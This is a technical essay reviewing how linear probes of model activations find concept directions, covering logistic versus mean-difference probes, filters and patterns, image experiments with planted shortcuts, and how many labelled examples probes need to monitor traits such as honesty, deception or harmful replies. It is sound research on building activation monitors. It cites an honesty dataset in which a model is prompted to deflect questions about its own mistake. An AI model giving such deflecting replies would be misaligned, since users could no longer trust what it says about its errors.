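The probe's direction tilts away from the concept axis because its only borderline examples happen to link the concept with the nuisance feature. Fifty thousand ordinary examples could not correct this, but adding a positive at (0.5, −1) and a negative at (−0.5, 1) breaks the link and returns the max-margin direction exactly to the concept axis.

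Borderline examples affect the direction differently from other outliers. If the borderline pair is replaced with a single positive at (3, 150), which has an extreme nuisance value but lies on the correct side, the mean difference turns by 26 degrees because that one value shifts the average. The max-margin direction does not move, and the default logistic probe turns by less than 1 degree. Averaging therefore makes a direction less sensitive to borderline examples but more sensitive to extreme ones. Carmichael and Marron mention the spatial median as another measure of a class's centre, and a difference of medians would be less sensitive to extreme examples.

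A two-dimensional illustration also exaggerates how unequally the samples influence the probe's direction. With thousands of dimensions, a handful of samples near the boundary can dominate only when most of the variation lies in a few dimensions.

### A dispute over a gender probe

Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, looked for the direction that language models use to represent gender. In an early experiment, Fabien trained a linear classifier to separate sentences about men from sentences about women using GPT-2's activations about halfway through its 48 layers. Fabien then removed the classifier's direction from the activations while the model ran.

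Removing the classifier's direction changed very little. A newly trained classifier could still tell the sentences apart with 90% accuracy, down from 95%. The model's preference for the pronoun ("he" or "she") that matched the sentence, measured so that 1 is the maximum and 0 means no preference, fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. The experimenter found another direction by training a projection against a classifier, and it had a cosine of 0.6 with the first. Removing this second direction reduced the accuracy of new classifiers to about 50%, which is chance, and lowered the preference to 0.73. The two directions differed more clearly when the experimenter flipped the sign of the activation along each one instead of removing it. The preference fell to 0.68 for the classifier's direction and reversed to −0.29 for the other.

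In the online discussion that followed, one commenter cited Wentworth's essay *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*. The commenter did not expect such a classifier to find a robust representation of gender, even if the model had one, and guessed that it had mostly measured outliers or borderline labels. The experimenter replied that the classifier labelled almost every sentence correctly, so it could not have learned only about outliers, but that it had found a correlation between activations and labels that the model might not use. The commenter answered that when one boundary separates the classes almost perfectly, many others usually do too, and that outliers and borderline cases mostly determine which one the classifier learns.

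The commenter is right that high accuracy does not show that a probe's direction is typical of the examples it classifies. In the example with 102 points, the max-margin probe classifies all hundred ordinary points correctly, but the other two determine its direction. The experimenter's reply shows only that the classifier picked up something common to most of the sentences, not that its direction is typical of them.

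It is much less clear whether borderline sentences caused the failure in GPT-2. The experimenter reported that the two classes always overlapped slightly, so there was no empty gap with a few isolated examples at its edges. Changing the ridge penalty also made no difference. If a few borderline sentences had turned the direction, a strong enough penalty should have turned it back towards the mean difference and changed the effect of removing the direction.

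The result can also be explained without borderline sentences. Ravfogel, who developed both removal methods that the experiment drew on, said in the discussion that the result had surprised the methods' developers too. They had set out to prove that removing a classifier's direction was the best way to hide a concept, but found that this is not true for classification.

The earlier example with activations of the form (t + f, f), where t is the concept and f an unrelated feature, shows how this can happen. The classifier (1, −1) reads t perfectly, but removing its direction leaves the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to t + 2f and so still contains the concept. Removing the mean difference, (1, 0), leaves only f, which is unrelated to the concept. The classifier's direction is the wrong one to remove here even with unlimited data, because recovering t requires subtracting f.

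Later work on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, supports the same conclusion. Fabien took pairs such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", and replaced the component of one sentence's activation along a direction with the other's. If the direction carries everything the model uses about gender, the prediction should change to match the other sentence. The probe's direction did almost as badly as the difference between the model's output vectors for "she" and "he". The probe did better in GPT-2. In a later note, Fabien reported that removing the mean difference still worked reasonably well on text with the pronouns and names swapped, where a more elaborate method had become much less effective.

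These results are good evidence that a classifier's direction can miss what the model uses, but they fit both explanations. Refitting the probe without its highest-pull sentences and repeating the removal would help to tell them apart. Removing the new direction should affect the model much more than before if borderline sentences caused the problem, but should still have little effect if the classifier was compensating for correlated features.

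### When the two directions agree

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) measured how far logistic and mean-difference directions differ in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B for two traits, compassion and honesty. For each trait, they wrote 50 training scenarios and had each model respond under opposite system prompts. In the honesty scenarios, the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The two honesty prompts are identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

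They averaged the activations over each response and trained a logistic probe with the default penalty at every layer. The table gives the cosine between the probe's direction and the mean difference, averaged over layers, and the corresponding angle.

| Model and trait | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, compassion | 0.99 | 8° |
| Qwen, compassion | 0.98 | 11° |
| Llama, honesty | 0.94 | 20° |
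| Qwen, honesty | 0.80 | 37° |

The two directions are nearly the same for compassion, where the classes are far apart, and differ most for honesty in Qwen, where the classes overlap more. Herbster and colleagues explain that with more overlap, the logistic boundary rotates to improve classification. This fits the pull formula. If every example is far from the boundary and at a similar distance, the pulls are nearly equal, so the logistic direction is close to a plain difference of averages. With overlap, the pulls become unequal and the averages shift towards the borderline examples.

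There are only four pairs of model and trait, and they differ in more than overlap. "Overlap" here means that the classes' spreads overlap along particular directions. Some boundary almost certainly still separates the honesty probe's 100 training responses perfectly, because the activations have thousands of dimensions. A large gap between the class means doesn't guarantee agreement either. In the example with 102 points, the means are almost 6 units apart, but two borderline examples still turn a weakly penalised probe by 40 degrees or more.

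A high cosine between the two directions is a useful sign that borderline examples have not turned the direction much. But it is weak evidence that either one is the concept direction, because both come from the same 50 scenarios and share their sampling noise. If the honest responses were consistently longer or more apologetic, both directions would reflect that difference.

Herbster and colleagues suggest that logistic regression may be preferable where separation is harder, because it optimises for telling the classes apart. This argument is fair for detection but less convincing for steering, because the rotation that improves classification can do so by cancelling unrelated features, as in the example with t and f.

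### Why a detector may need borderline examples

A detector should often cancel an unrelated feature. In the same example, a positive with t = 1 and f = −0.9 is borderline for the mean-difference probe, which gives it a score of only 0.1. Its activation is (0.1, −0.9), so a large pull towards it gives the second dimension a negative weight. Enough such examples turn the probe towards (1, −1), which makes no errors. The same process misled the probe in the example with 102 points, but it improves the probe here because the borderline examples reflect a stable relation between the features rather than a coincidence in two points.

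Giving borderline examples more weight makes statistical sense because their labels are more informative. If p is the predicted probability, an example's label gives information about the score in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 on the boundary and about 0.0066 at a margin of 5, roughly 38 times less. The label of an example far from the boundary is almost certain in advance, so it adds little information about where the boundary lies.

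That argument takes the activations as given and uses only the labels, but the positions of the activations are informative too. Efron (1975) calculated how much logistic regression loses by ignoring this information, compared with normal discriminant analysis. Discriminant analysis assumes that each class follows a normal distribution with the same covariance. It estimates the class means and the covariance, then calculates the boundary from them. When this assumption holds, logistic regression is typically between one half and two thirds as effective for statistically interesting values of the parameters. At one half, it needs about twice as many examples to do equally well.

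Logistic regression loses more efficiency as the classes move apart. In Efron's setting, with two equally common classes, it is about 90% as efficient as discriminant analysis when the means are two standard deviations apart, 64% at three and 34% at four. The best possible boundary has error rates of 16%, 7% and 2% in these cases. As the classes separate, fewer examples lie near the boundary, so logistic regression has less to learn from. Discriminant analysis still learns from every example, because even those far from the boundary help to locate their class's mean.

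Efron's result therefore counts against relying on borderline examples when labels are few and the classes are well separated, as is often the case for concept probes. But the result assumes that each class is normally distributed and that the sample grows while the number of dimensions stays fixed. Discriminant analysis also has to estimate the covariance, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for activations with 4,096 dimensions. 200 examples are too few to estimate it well without strong further assumptions. The mean difference avoids this problem by treating all dimensions as equally variable and uncorrelated. Logistic regression makes no assumption about how the activations are distributed, which is its main advantage when they are not normal.

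### Ambiguous labels

The information argument also depends on the labels of borderline examples being right. For concepts such as deception, people are often least sure of these labels. One annotator may label a true but misleading reply as deceptive, and another may label it as honest. If the reply's activation lies on the boundary, it has a pull of 0.5, and the annotator's label determines which way.

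A plainly wrong label on a typical example is worse. At a margin of −5 the pull is 0.993, so one mislabelled example outweighs about 148 correctly labelled ones at margin 5. The earlier dataset had fifty positives at (3, 0) and fifty negatives at (−3, 0). If we add a positive example at (3, 1) but label it negative, a boundary can still separate the labelled classes perfectly, but only by using the nuisance dimension to tell (3, 1) from (3, 0). The max-margin direction becomes (1, −6), which is 81 degrees off the concept axis, while the mean difference moves by 0.2 degrees. The max-margin probe still classifies every training example as labelled, so the wrong label can't be detected from its training score.

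One response is to use labels that record annotators' uncertainty, such as 0.5 instead of 0 or 1 when they are evenly split. The example's pull is then the difference between 0.5 and the predicted probability. This difference is zero on the boundary, so the example affects the direction only if its predicted probability moves away from 0.5.

### Filtering, penalties and averaging

Another option is to drop the doubtful examples, for instance by keeping only statements that the model answers correctly and with high confidence. This makes sense for a truth probe because, if the model has not learned whether a statement is true, the label describes the world and not anything the model represents. Filtering would also remove the borderline pair from the example with 102 points and return the direction to the concept axis.

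But filtering can also create a bias. Suppose again that activations have the form (t + f, f), that f is 1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability, and that the model's answer follows the first dimension, t + f. Over all the examples, f averages out and the mean difference is (2, 0), which is the right direction. The model answers correctly only when f has the same sign as t, so keeping only the correctly answered examples makes f look like part of the concept. The positives are then at (2.5, 1.5) and the negatives at (−2.5, −1.5), so the mean difference becomes (5, 3), which is 31 degrees off. The logistic direction is off by the same angle.

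Filtering the test set in the same way would hide the probe's bias, because the probe classifies all the remaining examples correctly. It is safer to filter only the training set and report accuracy on the dropped examples separately.

A stronger ridge penalty keeps every example and makes their pulls on the direction more equal. In the example with 102 points, a penalty 100 times the default reduces the tilt from 14 degrees to 1. Accuracy can't guide the choice of penalty if the validation examples resemble the training examples, because every setting in the table classifies the training set perfectly. A rule that breaks ties in favour of the stronger penalty, as RAPTOR's does, would choose well here. If f is a stable feature that the detector should subtract, the rule does no harm, because the settings then differ in accuracy and the tie-break doesn't apply.

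Averaging the activations, as the mean difference does, reduces the influence of borderline examples the most. Averaging many separately trained probes helps less. Suppose someone resamples each class of the 102-point dataset with replacement, trains a max-margin probe on each resample and averages the directions. Each of the two borderline examples is missing from about 36% of the resamples. The probe is 63 degrees off the concept axis when both are present, which happens in 40% of resamples, 16 degrees off when only one is present, and aligned with the axis when neither is. The average direction is about 33 degrees off, roughly half the tilt of a probe trained on the full dataset.

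*StefanHex's Shortform* describes a way to combine averaging with logistic regression. Within each class, the method shuffles each dimension's values separately across the examples, then trains the probe on the shuffled data. This keeps the class means but breaks the correlations between dimensions. In the 102-point example, shuffling will almost certainly pair the borderline positive's x-value of 0.5 with a y-value of 0, and its y-value of 1 with an x-value of 3. The same happens among the negatives, so the max-margin direction returns to the concept axis. Comparing this probe with the plain mean difference also gives an idea of how much a small sample affects the result.

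Like averaging, shuffling prevents a probe from learning to subtract f, because shuffling destroys the relation between f and the first dimension. Anyone who needs both a good detector and a direction for steering may therefore do better to train two probes and use the borderline examples only for the detector.

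## Experiments in which the true concept direction is known

Unlimited data would stop sampling noise and a few stray borderline examples from affecting a probe's direction, but the best detector could still point in a different direction from the concept. Haufe and colleagues explained why in a 2014 paper on brain imaging, and Fel, Kowal and colleagues apply the explanation to concept probes in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). They distinguish a filter, the weight vector that detects the concept best, from a pattern, the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes.

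### Filters and patterns

Suppose that activations have two dimensions and that the class means differ by (4, 0), so the pattern lies along the first dimension. Within each class, the activations are normally distributed with covariance

Σ = (2, 1; 1, 1),

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first dimension has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and the covariance between them is 1. This happens, for example, if a nuisance feature f adds the same amount to both dimensions and independent noise e affects only the first, with e and f each having variance 1. The second dimension has the same distribution in both classes, so it is useless for detecting the concept by itself.

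For normal classes that share a covariance, the best linear filter is the inverse covariance times the difference between the means:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) = (1, −1; −1, 2) × (4, 0) = (4, −4).

Its direction is (1, −1), 45 degrees from the concept direction. Subtracting the second dimension from the first cancels f and leaves only e. This halves the variance of the scores without reducing the gap between the classes.

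| Direction | Gap between class means | Variance within a class | AUROC | Angle from concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, (1, −1) | 4 | 1 | 0.998 | 45° |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.977 | 0° |

Multiplying the filter by the covariance recovers the pattern:

Σ × (1, −1) = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0).

This works because each entry of the product is the covariance between one dimension and the filter's score. The second dimension contains only f, which the filter cancels from its score, so its entry is zero even though its weight is as large as the first dimension's. Similarly, *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* notes that a point in a brain scan with no relevant information can still get a large weight if it helps cancel noise it shares with informative points.

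*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) observes that a filter's direction can therefore depend more on the noise than on the concept. In the earlier example, the activation was (t + f, f), with no independent noise. A perfect filter there has to be at right angles to (1, 1), the direction of f. The filter would still lie along the same line if the concept lay along (2, 1) or (3, −1) instead of (1, 0).

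The two directions coincide if the noise along the concept direction is uncorrelated with the noise at right angles to it, for example when the noise has equal variance in every direction.

However, multiplying by the covariance does not add information about the concept. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the recovered pattern depends on the filter only through its predictions. When labels are few and dimensions outnumber examples, a probe's training scores can exactly equal the labels. The covariance between the activations and the scores is then the covariance between the activations and the labels, which points along the mean difference. Two such probes can have very different directions but yield the same pattern on their training set, with the same sampling noise as the mean difference.

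Fel and colleagues place the filter and the mean difference on a single scale, according to how much weight each gives to the variance of the activations along its direction. A least-squares probe, which learns the filter, maximises the squared correlation between its score and the label. The mean difference maximises that squared correlation multiplied by the variance. In the worked example with balanced classes, the filter has a squared correlation of 0.80 and a total variance of 2.5, giving a product of 2. The mean difference has a lower squared correlation, 0.67, but a variance of 6, giving a larger product of 4. Giving the variance even more weight turns the direction towards the one in which the activations vary most, whatever causes that variation.

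They tested this scale on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, the background always matched the type of bird, so a classifier could succeed by using either. They trained classifiers on the activations of a fixed image model and penalised any reliance on the background direction, which they estimated from pictures of the same birds on both backgrounds. If the direction was right, the classifier should still work when the bird and background did not match.

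With the pure filter, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was only about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as the variance got more weight and levelled off around the weight that the mean difference gives it. In the main experiments with fixed activations, penalties along the mean difference raised this accuracy above 94% for both classifiers. A nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 points better with somewhat more weight on the variance, but the mean difference has the practical advantage of needing no tuning.

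### Why detecting and steering need different directions

The same geometry explains why a good detector can be a poor direction for steering. In the example with activations (t + f, f), adding the truth direction, (1, 0), to an activation changes only t. The best detector, (1, −1), equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), which is twice the truth direction minus the direction of the unrelated feature. Adding it raises t by 2 but also lowers f by 1. If f represented how formal the text is, steering with the detector would also make the text less formal.

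The filter can nevertheless have a larger effect on the model than the mean difference. A later layer that reads t without interference from f should compute the first dimension minus the second. Adding a vector of length 1 along the filter changes that result by 1.41, compared with 1 for the mean difference. Adding the filter also causes an unwanted change in f, so a steering experiment has to measure side effects as well as the change in the target behaviour. Marks and Tegmark's interventions on language models give some evidence about which direction works better in practice.

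### Concepts planted in images

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the two kinds of direction in image networks where they could add a concept themselves. They used three datasets:

- **Skin lesions.** They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of 25,331 images, so that a network could use the timestamp as a shortcut to the diagnosis.
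- **Hand X-rays.** They brightened 20% of the images in one of five age groups. The network's task was to predict the age group.
- **Synthetic birds.** They generated ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. The other parts were random, so only the defining part was informative.

An earlier version of the paper used the networks VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. The final version added several others, including vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens.

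To find the true direction, they ran a network on the same image with and without the concept and subtracted one activation from the other. For the birds, they replaced the defining part with a random alternative. They then calculated the cosine between each candidate direction and this difference, averaged over all images.

In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the mean difference had a significantly higher cosine similarity with the true direction than the direction found by a support vector machine. The support vector machine separated the classes better. The other networks and classifiers, including logistic regression, showed the same trade-off.

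This comparison somewhat favours the mean difference. The average of the differences between paired images is itself a difference between two means, so the test partly measures how well mean differences from two sets of images match. This average is still a sensible standard for steering, because it captures how adding the concept changes the activations. Even a perfect estimate can have an average cosine below 1, because the same timestamp may change the activations differently in different images.

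Multiplying one dimension of the activations by 10 multiplies that entry of the mean difference by 10. It divides an unpenalised logistic probe's weight for that dimension by 10, which leaves every score unchanged. If both directions start at (1, 1), they become (10, 1) and (0.1, 1), which are 79 degrees apart. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling each dimension before training brought the classifiers' directions closer to the true one, though the mean difference was still closer. They also found that the classifiers' directions differed most from the true one in the dimensions with the highest variance.

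**Correlated noise.** They also derived how far the noise tilts a filter in two dimensions. Suppose the concept lies along (1, 0), a nuisance feature with variance 1 lies at 45 degrees to it, and every dimension has independent noise with variance σ². The direction that minimises the noise for a fixed gap between the classes is

(1, −0.5/(σ² + 0.5)).

Surprisingly, the best detector tilts further from the concept as the independent noise shrinks. It is 18 degrees off with σ² = 1 and 40 degrees off with σ² = 0.1, and the angle approaches 45 degrees as the noise disappears. The result also held in a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and 100 extra distracting signals, where the mean difference stayed close to the concept but the support vector machine did not.

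In two-dimensional simulations, the classifiers' directions varied with penalty strength and the random sample, especially when data were scarce. When Pahde and colleagues reduced the number of labelled examples in the timestamp image experiment, the mean difference stayed closer to the true direction than the classifiers' directions did.

As more images without a timestamp were labelled positive, the classifiers' directions deteriorated rapidly, but the direction of the mean difference hardly changed. This is because if a random fifth of the images labelled positive are really negatives, the difference between the means shrinks to 80% of its length but keeps its direction. Errors that are not random, such as annotators mistaking rulers for timestamps, would change its direction.

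### Sensitivity tests and shortcut correction

A wrong concept direction can lead to wrong conclusions about what a network uses. Kim and colleagues' test measures the share of pictures whose class score rises along a concept direction, which is about 0.5 if the concept has no consistent effect. Pahde and colleagues first tried a simulated classifier with weights (1, −1) and a concept along (1, 1). The concept does not affect this classifier's output, because the two vectors are at right angles. The mean difference correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, whereas the sensitivity from the support vector machine depended on the angle of the noise.

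They then used the synthetic birds, where the network must rely on the defining part, so the share should be far from 0.5. With the mean difference, the share was 0 or 1 for all ten classes in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. The classifiers' directions gave weaker results, even though most classifiers were more than 90% accurate on new images. In ResNet18, every method got a perfect score, apparently because the network's sensitivity to the concept was spread over the whole image, so noise in irrelevant regions mattered less.

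The correction experiments are a harder test because they change the network. Pahde and colleagues trained each network on images with the planted shortcut, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on how fast its output changes along the estimated direction. If the direction is correct, fine-tuning should stop the network from using the shortcut. The table shows each network's accuracy when every test image has the added brightness or timestamp.

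| Network | Brightness: uncorrected | Logistic | Mean difference | Timestamp: uncorrected | Logistic | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 50% | 63% | 75% | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet50 | 48% | 55% | 59% | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 46% | 75% | 75% | 55% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision transformer | 38% | 62% | 61% | 67% | 72% | 73% |

The mean difference is much better in VGG16, but only slightly better or no better elsewhere. In VGG16, it also reduced the share of the network's decision attributed to the timestamp from 62% to 26%, while the logistic direction reduced it to 54%. The support vector machine came closer on brightness, at 70%, but it reduced accuracy on normal X-rays from 78% to 69%. The mean difference did not change that accuracy.

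The vision transformer is the most relevant of the four to language models because its architecture is the most similar. The two directions did about equally well in it. The transformer experiments used only the last linear layer, so they do not show what would happen in earlier layers.

Real artefacts also gave less clear results. Some of the skin pictures contain band-aids, and every method of correcting for them gave similar accuracy. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to band-aids having little effect on ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0 even before correction.

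In the earlier version of the paper, Pahde and colleagues reported that the mean difference raised ResNet18's accuracy on the brightened X-rays from 48% to only 67%, while the logistic direction raised it to 74%. On the timestamp images, the mean difference did better than the logistic direction (73% against 60%), but accuracy on normal images fell from 84% to 76%. They suggest that other relevant signals that correlate with the brightness direction may explain the X-ray result.

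### When nuisance variation correlates with the label

The main limit of this argument is that the mean difference gives the concept direction only if nuisance variation is uncorrelated with the label. If f in the worked example is on average s higher in positive examples than in negative ones, the class means differ by (4 + s, s), and both directions change.

| Shift s | Mean difference | Angle from concept | Best filter | Angle from concept |
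|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0) | 0° | (4, −4) | −45° |
| 2 | (6, 2) | 18° | (4, −2) | −27° |
| 4 | (8, 4) | 27° | (4, 0) | 0° |
| 6 | (10, 6) | 31° | (4, 2) | 27° |

The mean difference tilts towards f because f differs between the classes. The filter subtracts less of f as f becomes more useful for predicting the label, and eventually starts adding it. At s = 4 these two effects cancel and the filter points exactly along the concept, but one could not tell this from the data. Multiplying any of these filters by the covariance gives the mean difference in the same row, including its error.

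At s = 6, both probes have an AUROC of almost 1 on data like their training set. When f no longer differs between the classes, the AUROC falls to 0.93 for the mean difference and 0.94 for the filter. Probes trained without the correlation reach 0.977 and 0.998, respectively. Language-model datasets often contain such correlations, for instance between whether a statement is true and how closely its terms are associated.

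Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, planted correlated concepts. They trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs and put a timestamp on 40% of the blond pictures and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to 50% of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without one. If the effects on the activations add up, the mean difference for "timestamp" contains 0.4 times the direction for "box".

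Removing this direction while the network ran made it only slightly more accurate on pictures with added timestamps and much less accurate on normal ones. Losing information about the timestamp alone is unlikely to explain that drop, because the network was predicting hair colour, which has nothing to do with timestamps. Timestamps were 80 times as common on pictures of blond people as on other pictures, so the direction probably also contained much of what the network used to recognise blond hair.

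Steering has the same problem. In a model that generates faces, adding the mean difference for "wearing a necktie" also added moustaches and glasses, because these features often occur together in the training pictures.

Erogullari and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the directions for many concepts together, penalising any pair that is not at right angles. With the adjusted directions, the network did well both with and without timestamps, and adding neckties to generated faces changed the rest of the picture less.

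This approach requires labels for the concepts that might interfere. It also assumes that the directions of different concepts should be at right angles, which need not be true of a network's representations. In the worked example, the directions of the concept and f are at 45 degrees, so forcing them to be at right angles would make at least one of them wrong. Erogullari and colleagues checked the adjusted directions partly by their AUROC, but the results of removing and adding concepts are better evidence.

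Where possible, it is safer to break the correlation in the examples used to estimate the direction. Fel and colleagues made the background independent of the bird by showing each bird on both backgrounds, even though the two always matched in the classifier's training data. A probe trained on sentence pairs that differ only in the concept would have the same advantage.

### Planted concepts and learned ones

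Experiments with planted concepts can show that a method fails to find the right direction. Suppose an experimenter adds a timestamp to otherwise identical images, and a support vector machine misses the timestamp's direction. Its accuracy in classifying deception is then no reason to trust the direction it finds for deception. Success with a timestamp is harder to generalise to other concepts, because a timestamp is unusually easy. It is either present or absent, looks similar in every picture, and can be added without changing anything else.

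It is much harder to add deception to a reply without changing anything else. Turning an honest reply into a deceptive one changes its words, and often its length, tone and likelihood. The difference between the two replies' activations includes all of these changes. Averaging over many pairs removes the changes that vary at random, but not those that usually accompany deception. If the model represents lying about a fact differently from misleading someone with a true statement, there may also be no single deception direction to recover.

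Even for a timestamp, the experimenter knows only the change in the picture and the resulting change in the activations. Later layers may use just part of the change in the activations. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson et al., 2025) introduced Elements, a synthetic dataset with a known relationship between concepts and classes. Such datasets show which concepts a network ought to use for its task, but not which component of an activation it uses. For a concept that a language model learned by itself, researchers usually have neither a known relationship nor clean pairs.

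## Learning curves: how many labelled examples a probe needs

A developer who wants to monitor a concept has to decide how many examples to label or generate. The usual evidence is a learning curve, which plots a probe's score on fixed test data against the number of training examples. Published results differ widely. Checkervarty cites Liu and colleagues (2024), who found truthfulness probes as accurate with 10 examples per dataset as with 800, but some of Checkervarty's own probes were still improving at 590 examples.

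### Three concepts on one scale

Checkervarty trained probes for three properties of conversations with an AI assistant: whether the situation is high-stakes, whether the reply could harm a person, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. Four test sets cover high-stakes situations, four cover harmful replies and six cover instruction-following, with 6,462 conversations in all. Nine of the ten sets about replies pair a positive and a negative reply to the same user message, so a probe that detected only the topic would score no better than chance on those nine.

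Four language models wrote the training data. A general prompt gave them a definition of the concept and one example, and a detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, half of them positive, usually with eight random draws at each size. The probes used activations from layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT, scored each token and took a weighted average of the scores. The table gives the AUROC of probes trained on data from the detailed prompt, averaged over the test sets and the four generators.

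| Training conversations | 10 | 30 | 80 | 170 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful reply | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Instruction-following | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Checkervarty counts a curve as saturated once no further doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 to the AUROC. High-stakes probes saturated at 110 to 170 conversations and harmful-reply probes at 110 to 350. For instruction-following, the curves for two generators saturated at 350, and the other two were still rising at 590.

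A saturation point depends on the threshold and on which sizes one happens to test. To compare all the curves on one scale, Checkervarty fitted each with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (m/n)ᵏ).

A(n) is the AUROC with n training examples, L is the curve's starting value, U is the value it approaches, and k sets how steeply it rises. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples at which the AUROC is halfway between L and U. Its median is 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction-following.

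A probe that has reached only half its gain is rarely useful. If k is 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times the half-gain size, which is about 200 examples when m is 22 and about 1,500 when m is 164. A small half-gain size doesn't imply a good probe. On one set of harmful replies, probes trained with the general prompt had half-gain sizes of 10 to 19, but their fitted levels were only 0.72 to 0.81.

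The three concepts kept their order on three smaller models, although the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, barely learned instruction-following. Across 383 curves from all four models, the choice of test set explains 42–45% of the variance in the logarithm of m, mostly because of which concept the set tests. The generator, the probed model and the prompt together explain less than 10%. About half of the variance remains unexplained, and for a third of the curves that rise at all, the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten. The medians are good evidence for the order of these three concepts, but the estimate of m from any single curve is weak.

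The probes also used more labels than the curves show. Checkervarty chose when to stop training by testing each probe on a separate development set of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations from the same sources as the test sets. A developer who has seen no real traffic could not do this, and might get a worse probe from the same 80 generated examples.

### Why instruction-following needs more examples

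The number of test sets, six for instruction-following and four for each of the other concepts, cannot explain why their median half-gain sizes differ by a factor of more than seven. Even if examples of one kind of conversation were useless for every other kind, a mix of six kinds would need only 1.5 times as many examples as a mix of four.

To test a different explanation, Checkervarty sorted the training conversations into kinds according to which test set they resembled. The kinds of high-stakes situation are chatbot conversations, clinical documents, doctor-patient dialogues and requests to software tools. The kinds of instruction failure include refusing a harmless question, contradicting a supplied document and answering the previous question again. For each kind, Checkervarty compared probes trained on that kind alone, on the whole mix, and on the mix without that kind. Checkervarty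 also trained a probe on one kind and scored it on the others. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for generated conversations and the second is for real ones.

| Concept | Half-gain size, own kind only | Half-gain size, whole mix | Share of gain without own kind | AUROC on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 / 12 | 8 / 16 | 95% / 95% | 0.98 / 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 7 / 9 | 18 / 20 | 90% / 76% | 0.86 / 0.75 |
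| Instruction-following | 11 / 17 | 117 / 75 | 67% / 51% | 0.80 / 0.59 |

For every concept, a probe needs only about 7 to 11 generated examples of one kind of conversation to reach half the gain on that kind. The concepts differ mainly in coverage, which is how far examples of one kind help with the others. With generated data, a probe for instruction-following needs about 10 times as many examples as probes for the other two concepts when the examples are mixed, but only 1.6 times as many when they are all of the kind being tested. On a logarithmic scale, coverage accounts for 79% of the difference in examples needed with generated data and 66% with real conversations.

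This result makes intuitive sense because a dangerous operation and a tornado warning both involve serious consequences, which a model may represent similarly wherever they occur. Refusing a harmless question and repeating an old answer have little in common except their relation to what the user asked.

Coverage also helps explain why the published answers differ. Liu and colleagues used 10 examples per dataset, so their probes saw many kinds of statement even at the smallest training size, and adding datasets kept improving them. A probe's performance can therefore level off at 10 examples of each kind, while the probe still needs hundreds in total if the concept covers many kinds and training on one doesn't help with the others.

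Checkervarty proposes a way to estimate the total in advance. The developer lists the K kinds of conversation that the concept covers, generates examples of each, and measures the AUROC T of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. The whole mix should then need about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as one kind. If the kinds are interchangeable, T is 1 and R is 1. If a probe trained on one kind is at chance on the others, T is 0.5 and R is K. With six kinds and a T of 0.80, as for generated instruction-following data, R is 3.

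The measured median there was 6.3, so the rule's estimate was less than half the measured value. For individual kinds, the rule came within a factor of two in 12 of 14 cases with real data and 8 of 13 with generated data. Guessing R = 3 every time would have done so in 9 cases with real data and 6 with generated data, so the rule is a modest improvement on a fixed guess. It works best with real labelled conversations, but a developer who has those could measure the learning curve directly.

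### Generated and real examples

For probes trained on real conversations of the right kind, the fitted curves approached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on every test set. For probes trained on generated conversations, the median level the curves approached was 0.84 for instruction-following and about 0.95 for the other two concepts. Instruction-following probes trained on 110 real conversations had an average AUROC of 0.88, higher than those trained on 590 generated conversations from three of the four generators. The real training conversations came from the same sources as the test sets, so this comparison is the most favourable case for real data.

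Adding more generated data of the same kind doesn't close the gap and sometimes widens it. With the general prompt, probes trained on instruction-following conversations written by Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.78 at 80 examples but only 0.71 at 590. With a larger sample, the probe may learn more patterns specific to the generator.

Describing the test conversations to the generator helps much more. For instruction-following, the detailed prompt raised the AUROC at 590 examples by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 read the files for six test sets and wrote five prompts for each. The prompts for a single test set gave AUROCs up to 0.23 apart at 590 examples, but the prompts that stayed close to the test set gave nearly the same half-gain size. A developer is unlikely to match these scores, because Claude had read the test conversations.

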